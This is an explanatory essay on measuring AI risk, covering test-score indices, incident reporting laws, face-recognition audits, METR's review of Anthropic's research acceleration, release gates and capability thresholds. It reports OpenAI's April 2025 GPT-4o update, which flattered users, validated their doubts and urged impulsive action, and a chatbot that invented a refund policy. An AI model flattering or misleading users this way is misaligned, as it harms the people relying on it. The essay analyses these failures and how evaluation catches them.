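Using the highest test score as the overall score prevents a good result on one test from hiding a bad result on another, but it can misrepresent whether a system has improved. If the developers of application C fixed only its answers to the script, its overall score could fall from 6.30 to 3.39 with no change for the people in the field test. If they instead halved the risk in the field test, the overall score would stay at 6.30.

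Greenberg and colleagues name three recurring problems: unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and broken rules. The evidence for the first two is thin, because annotators completed only 62 assessments in the category that covers unnatural dialogue and 65 in the one for superfluous content. The three applications also had nearly identical scores for superfluous content (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and 4.69 for all three in red teaming), which would be surprising for different systems with different tasks. These scores may have more to do with how NIST processed sparse data than with the applications.

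The third problem depends on how annotators interpreted the rules. When they gave a definite answer about whether an application had broken a rule, they answered "yes" 29% of the time in the uncalibrated data (185 of 630) and 18% in the calibrated data (49 of 267). Calibration usually means getting annotators to apply the same standards, but the two sets may also cover different conversations. Users and annotators may also have been answering different questions. Application B's field testers gave it the lowest possible risk score for revealing spoilers, while annotators scored its rule-breaking in the same test at 3.26. The annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld, which the testers' question did not cover.

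NIST chose which questions would count towards the index only after the testing, but plans to choose them beforehand in future. It also intends to add measures of uncertainty and to consider weighting the questions. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says that ARIA is not meant for oversight or certification. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run a similar evaluation. An organisation could use such an evaluation to compare two versions of its system, but the pilot's published scores don't include a comparison of this kind.

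### Consultation that changes something

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers trained a model on a constitution based on the results and compared it with a similar model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's rules gave less biased answers on the BBQ benchmark. The similar results on the other tests make it less likely that better reasoning explains the lower bias.

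When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this exercise, to the constitution. The consultation therefore changed a product, but the company decided what to adopt. The participants were a cross-section of the public, not people whom a chatbot had harmed.

Critics call such consultation token when the people consulted have no power over the result. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban policy, ranked forms of public participation on a ladder and placed consultation among the "tokenism" rungs, below partnership and citizen control. Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020) warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning, where an organisation involves people to make a system look legitimate. An organisation could hold the consultations that NIST's Measure 4.3 calls for without changing anything afterwards.

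This criticism is strongest when an organisation claims that a system is fair or acceptable because it consulted people. It matters less when the aim is to find failures, since a customer who explains why she gave up provides useful evidence even if she has no vote. In either case, the retailer can let others judge the consultation by publishing what people asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest.

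### Incident databases and reporting duties

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a more automated monitor. Its software scans news from around the world and separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Both depend heavily on what journalists cover, so a leaked address at a small retailer would probably appear in neither.

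Legal duties to report can reach events that never make the news. The main ones in the EU and California are:

| | EU, high-risk AI systems | California, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The provider | The developer |
| Kinds of event | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Certain cases of tampering, catastrophic harm, loss of control and evasion of safeguards |
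| Usual limit | 15 days | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |

The EU's reporting duty comes from Article 73 of the AI Act. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission describes the duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The Commission also wants the reports to be compatible with the OECD's work.

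It is less clear whom Article 73 binds today. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, keeps August 2, 2026 as the general starting date but delays the main rules for high-risk systems. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that these rules apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is not delayed, so on its wording it already applies. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are delayed, so few providers may have a clear duty to report before December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

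California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report certain kinds of incident, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarises. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. Cal OES will instead produce an anonymised summary each year, with the first due in 2027. Outsiders will probably be able to see how many incidents developers reported, but not whether a particular company's repair worked.

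Neither law would normally require the retailer to report a leaked address as an AI incident, though privacy law might require it to report the leak. For most everyday systems, the organisation's own incident log remains the main record.

### Rising counts, new failures and repairs

The number of incident reports depends on three quantities:

reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

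Suppose reports to the retailer rise from 40 to 90 a month while use of the assistant doubles and a new "report a problem" button raises the share of failures that customers report from 10% to 20%. At the old failure rate, these two changes would have raised reports to 160 a month. The actual 90 implies that the failure rate fell by 44%. The retailer could estimate the share of failures reported from a random sample of conversations, much as the supplier estimated what its filter had missed.

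Public databases seldom allow such a correction. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2023 and December 2024, from about 100 million to 300 million. The incidents involved many other systems, so dividing them by ChatGPT's users would not give a meaningful failure rate. But the comparison shows that incidents could rise by 56% whether AI was becoming safer or more dangerous per use. New reporting laws will also raise the number of known incidents, and the number could fall just because journalists lose interest.

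A single well-documented incident can still show that a kind of failure is possible. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay compensation. The case doesn't show how often chatbots invent refund rules, but it gives the retailer good reason to test for them and to treat them as a legal risk.

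Records also help people check repairs, especially when they continue after the first report. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas, and Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018 *Wired* found that the app could not identify gorillas even in pictures of gorillas, and the *New York Times* found much the same in 2023. Google had prevented the insult by blocking the category. Judged by the number of complaints, the repair would have looked like a complete success, whether or not the underlying model had become any better at telling people from animals.

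If the same failure returns after a repair, the repair was incomplete or a later update undid it. If no one reports it again, the repair may have worked, or customers may have stopped asking that question or reporting the answer. To check whether the repair worked, someone has to reproduce the failure on the old version and then try the same question, with variations, on the new one. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents and take corrective action. Until they have informed the authorities, providers must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. The retailer could likewise preserve evidence by storing the conversation, version, settings and policy text with each incident. It could also add each case to the tests that every later version must pass.

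## Independent tests and repeat audits

So far the retailer has written its own test cases, marked its own conversations and decided which complaints count as failures. Even an honest team can look hardest for the failures it knows how to fix, and it has little reason to keep looking once the numbers are good. An outsider can run tests the developer would not have chosen, and can publish the results even if the developer would rather keep them private.

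### Gender Shades and the re-audit

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products, from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. They suspected that existing sets of test faces hid a problem, because about 80% of the people in one set and 86% in another had lighter skin.

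Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the two researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. The portraits should have been easy to classify, since the politicians posed for them in steady light.

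Each product was wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 21% for Microsoft's product and almost 35% for the other two. Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50%.

The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

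| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Darker men, 2018 | Lighter women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

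All three companies from the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Chance can't explain falls of that size. Even IBM, which improved least, went from about 94 errors to 46 on 271 women. Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had named in public, had roughly the same error rates as the other three had a year earlier.

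This is good evidence that publicity helped, but not proof, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Kairos's error rate had dropped from 40% to 22.5% over the same months, it would have improved about as much as IBM without any publicity. The study also covered only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. Some of the three they named may already have been working on the problem.

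The re-audit also used the same portraits as the first audit, so a company could have tuned its new version to them. After its update, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own, similar set of faces. The re-audit found 17%, nearly five times as high. The pictures and perhaps the settings differed, so the gap doesn't prove that IBM was dishonest, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure could have seen far more errors than expected.

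A stronger design would have tested all five companies both times and added a second set of faces that none of them had seen. The estimated effect of publicity would then be the improvement among the named companies minus the improvement among the others.

### Results by group

Amazon's product was wrong about 110 of the 1,270 faces. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces (271) but more than three-quarters of the errors (85). Splitting the results only by sex gives an error rate of 19% for women, and splitting them only by skin type gives 15% for people with darker skin, both far below the 31% for darker-skinned women.

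An overall error rate also depends on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, an older US government benchmark. With that mix of people and the error rates in the table, the same Amazon product would have had an overall error rate of 3.0% instead of 8.7%. A buyer who saw only the 3.0% would have had no reason to ask whether error rates differed between groups.

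Results by group can be imprecise because the groups can be small. If 40 of the retailer's 500 test conversations are in Spanish and the assistant fails four of them, the failure rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. To narrow this interval, the retailer would have to make Spanish conversations a much larger share of the test than they are of its traffic, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they sought out parliaments with many darker-skinned members. The retailer should name the groups before testing, as it should with metrics.

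### NIST's hidden images

Amazon objected to the re-audit, arguing in part that guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. Amazon was right that the tasks differ, and an error rate for one is weak evidence about the other. NIST has tested face recognition since 2000. Developers submit working software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see, such as visa pictures and police mugshots.

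NIST keeps the images hidden, so it can use similar ones for years and still compare new software with old. The most accurate software of 2010 failed about 5% of the time when it searched a large database for a person who was in it. The failure rate was 4% by 2014 and 0.2% by 2018, an improvement that developers could hardly have achieved by fitting their software to the hidden images.

In December 2019 NIST published a study comparing the accuracy of 189 face recognition algorithms across demographic groups, using about 18 million photographs. It separated false matches, in which software mistakes two people for the same person, from missed matches, in which it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. Many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, while missed matches differed much less. Some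 algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, so the gap was not inevitable.

A ratio of this kind can stay the same while every group's error rate falls. Suppose software makes a false match once in 100,000 comparisons for one group and once in 1,000 for another. If an update cuts both rates to a tenth, the second group gets far fewer false matches, but its rate is still 100 times the first group's. A report on fairness therefore needs each group's error rate as well as the ratio. NIST has since added demographic results for newer software online.

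Large gaps in error rates between racial groups have persisted in software that police use. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, of a tool that searches police photographs. At one setting, the tool wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people, and 5.5% of Black people overall, but 9.9% of Black women.

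In July 2026 NIST started AITE, a programme that tests AI models on hidden data in much the same way. Hidden data protect strongly against contamination, but outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes, which researchers found in almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks. A developer that can submit many versions may still learn something about the hidden data from the scores. Companies can also decline voluntary tests. Amazon, for example, had not submitted its face-recognition software to NIST when the re-audit came out.

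### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anyone could buy access to face-analysis software and test it. One of the main questions about frontier AI (the most capable models) is how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Outsiders can't answer this just by buying access to a model, because much of the evidence is in unreleased models and private research records.

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic researching its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

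Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as CAISI's scale does. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
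|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that assumption can move the estimate almost to "no acceleration". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

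The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline, and Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025. If an index rises by 10 points a year and then by 19, its progress has become 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier pace had been a more typical 13 points a year, the same later progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Internal data on the scores of newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. METR could place these models on the timeline by the date most employees got to use them.

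The interviews and staff polls were weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this estimate as very loose evidence, and it measures the speed of individual work rather than the overall pace of research. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the results, and the experiment may fail.

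METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. There was no comparison group, and there could hardly have been one, because it would have required a version of Anthropic working without AI assistance.

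The link between well-specified tasks and broader real-world ability is also uncertain. Retellings can easily omit this uncertainty. For example, the summary of a story by AP (2026) says only that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR had read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two seemed plausible to it. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

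METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because no estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic announced its own decision on that threshold a few days later.

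An outside reviewer can also accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

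### Access and choice of method

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The main difficulty with such promises is in the title of an article from Brookings, a US think tank: *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators with this access still have to find evidence relevant to their question, and the company may influence what evidence there is to find.

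At Anthropic, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data about training such as the computing power used in each area, and forecasts. This was more than it had expected. But Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through the review Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask for or get a chance to run the unreleased models itself, so it might not have noticed if Anthropic had made a mistake in scoring them.

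Other reviews have had much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also written for METR, was based only on the company's internal report. Reviewers with such limited access can find gaps in an argument but not facts that the company left out.

The evaluator also needs to choose the method. Gender Shades depended on the researchers' choice of faces. An auditor limited to the IJB-A dataset would have had few darker-skinned women to test. At Anthropic, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, although the company controlled the evidence.

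### Freedom to publish

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did neither. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged that the redactions in another Anthropic report were justified on balance. This time it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

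In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it limits what it publishes because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It describes giving evaluators deep access as a way to be accountable without publishing everything. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

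That last argument has some force. If rapid acceleration is dangerous, a public account of how to achieve it could make matters worse. A company with no right to redact might also refuse to let evaluators in, and Mowshowitz accepts the redactions on those grounds, though he would have preferred fewer. However, the same right would let a company remove a finding that was merely embarrassing, and the public can't tell which kind of finding was removed. An outside party, such as a regulator, could reduce this problem by reading the full version and deciding whether each redaction was necessary.

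Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra holds that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to be right or wrong. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions instead and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and readers could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones, which they can't do from a verdict alone. By that standard, the November assessment was only a partial success, and METR openly acknowledged this.

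### Money, ties and competence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. In August, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it evaluates. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

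In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

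The point about access is the hardest to answer. METR has noted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, and it contradicted the company on the August report, which an evaluator under the company's influence would be unlikely to do. But outsiders can't know whether METR softened or left out anything else. The comparison with accountants is somewhat unfair, because METR has previously said that it does not claim to audit companies, but it is a reasonable warning to anyone who treats METR's work as an audit.

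An evaluator's ties to a company matter less when other people can repeat the test, and matter more as the company withholds more evidence. Gebru worked for Microsoft Research when she and Buolamwini tested Microsoft's product. Readers did not have to trust that she was impartial, because the paper described the portraits and how the researchers had labelled them, and anyone could buy the software.

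An evaluator's competence can be just as hard to judge from outside. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how to test frontier models and how such tests go wrong. Few people have that experience without having worked at or near an AI company, so a strict rule against ties to AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. The METR team spent roughly 27 person-weeks, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, on a question that Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about.

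### Who appoints the evaluator

Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, and a company with that choice could pick a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body to prevent this. The body would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The auditor would then have less reason to please the company, because the company could not decide whether to rehire it.

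Having a neutral body assign auditors would stop companies from choosing their own and address part of the funding problem. Auditors would still need a legal or contractual right to see internal data and publish their findings. A voluntary scheme may mainly attract the companies with the least to hide.

Public bodies can also come under pressure. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason to have private auditors under public oversight. On November 8, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. The story does not show that anyone changed a test result. But when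 a government both promotes its AI industry and tests that industry's products, outsiders have reason to ask who sees the results first and who can delay them.

For an ordinary system like a refund assistant, the retailer can secure most of these conditions in a contract. It could pay a testing firm a fixed fee before the work starts, give the firm access to the logs and both versions of the assistant, and let the firm write its own test conversations. The firm would keep half of these conversations secret for the next audit. The contract could allow the retailer to remove customers' personal details from the published report, but not the failure rates. A year later, the firm would rerun the old conversations along with the secret ones, to check that the retailer had improved the assistant and not just fixed the test cases it had seen.

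## How measurements change risk decisions

Suppose the testing firm confirms the retailer's own result, in which version A failed in 40 of 500 conversations and version B failed in 25. The managers still have to decide whether B should replace A, whether B may grant refunds without supervision, and what would make them take it out of service. If they set their limits after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose limits that B happens to meet.

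### From a result to an action

The retailer therefore writes its rules down before the test. Each rule names a measurement, a limit, an action and the person who decides.

| Measurement | Limit | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of A and B on the same 500 conversations | Whole 95% interval for the difference favours B | Replace version A | Service manager |
| B's failure rate on those conversations | Upper end of the 95% interval below 6% | Allow refunds without supervision | Head of customer service |
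| Serious failures in use | 11 or more in a week | Investigate within two days | Service manager |
| Confirmed leak of a customer's address | One | Turn off account look-ups at once | Engineer on duty |

The rules for replacing A and for unsupervised refunds are release gates. A measured result must satisfy them before the retailer releases a system or widens its use. The other rules trigger repair or withdrawal. The engineer on duty can turn off account look-ups without asking anyone, but only the head of customer service can turn them back on. A mistaken shutdown means an afternoon of slower service, while a delay could expose more addresses. B's developers should not hold any of these roles, because they have an interest in the answer.

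The retailer also needs a reason for the 6% limit. Its assistant handles about 10,000 conversations a week, and its staff have time to find and correct about 600 faulty ones, or 6%.

Version B satisfies the rule for replacing A, because the interval for the reduction in failures runs from 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. It doesn't satisfy the rule for unsupervised refunds. B's 5% failure rate is below the limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 3.4% to 7.3%, and its upper end is above the limit. (The simpler formula for a standard error gives an upper end of 6.9%, which is also too high.) At 7.3%, staff would have 730 faulty conversations to correct each week and time for only 600.

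So B can replace A while staff continue to approve its refunds. If the retailer had used a single gate for every decision, it would have rejected B and kept version A, which fails more often.

B missed the limit, but its true failure rate may still be 6% or lower. In a test of 500 conversations, a version can pass only if it fails in 19 or fewer (3.8%). If B's true rate is 5%, it has about a 13% chance of passing. The developers can improve B further or pay for a larger test, but a version with a true rate of 5% would need a test of about 4,200 conversations to have an 80% chance of passing.

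The benefit of this strictness is that a version with a true rate of exactly 6% would pass only about one time in 50. This protection weakens if the developers can repeat the test. If they tested the same version on ten fresh sets of 500 conversations and reported the best result, it would pass about 17% of the time. The rule therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require the developers to pool all their results.

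The retailer also has to review the metric itself, perhaps every six months, and sooner if customers report a kind of failure that the test doesn't cover, or if test scores rise while repeat contacts stay level. Whoever relaxes a limit should record the reason and apply the new limit only from the next version onwards. Otherwise a manager under pressure could raise the limit from 6% to 8% in order to approve B.

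Some metrics don't need a limit because they are useful for following a trend, but nobody has to act when they get worse. In 2025, OpenAI found that it had treated some important metrics this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided whether an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was ready to launch. OpenAI released these updates every few months. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (invented facts) more to track overall progress than to block launches. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying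 related problems.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests of the separate changes could not have shown this combined effect.

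Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the updated model behaved:

| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored prompts | Generally good | Poorly, because none was designed to measure it |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model | Hardly, because people tend to like flattering answers |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Partly, though they were more concerned about tone and style |

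OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an update that had good test results but made a few experts uneasy. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

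The programmer Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its human testers. A good result counts in favour of an update only if a bad update would have been less likely to produce it. In OpenAI's defence, a company that stopped for every vague objection would seldom release anything.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that one update in 20 is badly sycophantic. Such an update does well in an A/B test 90% of the time, because users enjoy it, and a sound update does well 80% of the time. Experts feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, a good A/B test and uneasy experts together multiply the odds of sycophancy by

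(0.90 / 0.80) × (0.50 / 0.10) = 5.6

This raises the probability from 5% to about 23%. The good A/B result makes sycophancy slightly more likely, so it can't outweigh the experts' doubts. At nearly one in four, the sensible decision would be to wait a few days and write a test for whatever was bothering the experts.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned an optional early test phase for some updates. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

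These changes address the failure fairly directly, but people can easily argue that a model has passed a qualitative gate, because there is no numerical threshold to miss. The result depends on who makes the decision and how much pressure that person is under, and OpenAI did not say who can now block a launch. The fast withdrawal may be easier for others to copy. OpenAI still had the previous version, had staff watching over the weekend and could reduce the problem within hours while it prepared the full rollback.

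### Limits on dangerous capabilities

OpenAI could release the sycophantic model, see the damage and reverse the decision. Companies that build frontier models also set limits for dangers that are too serious to discover by releasing a model, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these limits. It cites METR's count that, of 12 published company policies, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

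The limits are hard to compare because companies define them differently. For cyberattacks, OpenAI bases its limit on what a model can do, such as carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target without human help. Google DeepMind bases its limit on whether the model would add expected harm on a severe scale. The same test score could therefore put a model over OpenAI's limit but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a limit. It dropped the category from its policy in February 2026 but continued to test for it.

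Anterola and colleagues suggest translating such limits into expected harm per year:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raised the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm would be $360 million, so the model would add $160 million.

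The proposal also scales the estimated harm by how widely the model is available. Suppose that offering the model only to vetted customers cut the added harm to a quarter, from $160 million to $40 million. Under a limit of $100 million, the company could release the model to those customers but not to the public. A limit on capability alone would lead to the same decision for both releases, because the model's measured capability is the same.

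The weakness of an expected-harm limit is that its inputs are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues base their total for cybercrime on an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They present their success rates, attack volumes and release factors as illustrations, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. For now, an expected-harm limit is therefore most useful for making companies state their assumptions, so that outsiders can check, for example, whether doubling the success rate would change the decision.

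### When measurements arrive too late

Anthropic has a further threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it under the company's safety policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the baseline pace of progress. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

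The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" such a doubling. On October 26, 2026, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

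A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the assessment covers one model while the prospectus is about the company's future research.

Acting on an expectation makes sense when measurements are slow. A new model's benchmark score reflects research from months earlier, and it takes several models to show that a trend has changed. New safeguards take time too. If a company wants its safeguards to be ready when a model reaches some level of capability, it has to start while the measured value is still lower:

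latest safe starting point = limit − pace × (measurement delay + time to prepare)

Suppose a company's limit is 160 points on some capability scale, its measurements are four months old, and its safeguards take six months to build. If capability rises by two points a month, the company has to start building the safeguards when the measured score reaches 140. If AI doubles the pace to four points a month, it has to start at 120. If it waited for a measured score of 140, the actual score would already be 156. It would pass the limit a month later, five months before the safeguards were ready. An acceleration therefore lowers the score at which the company can safely start, at the time when its estimate of its own pace is most out of date.

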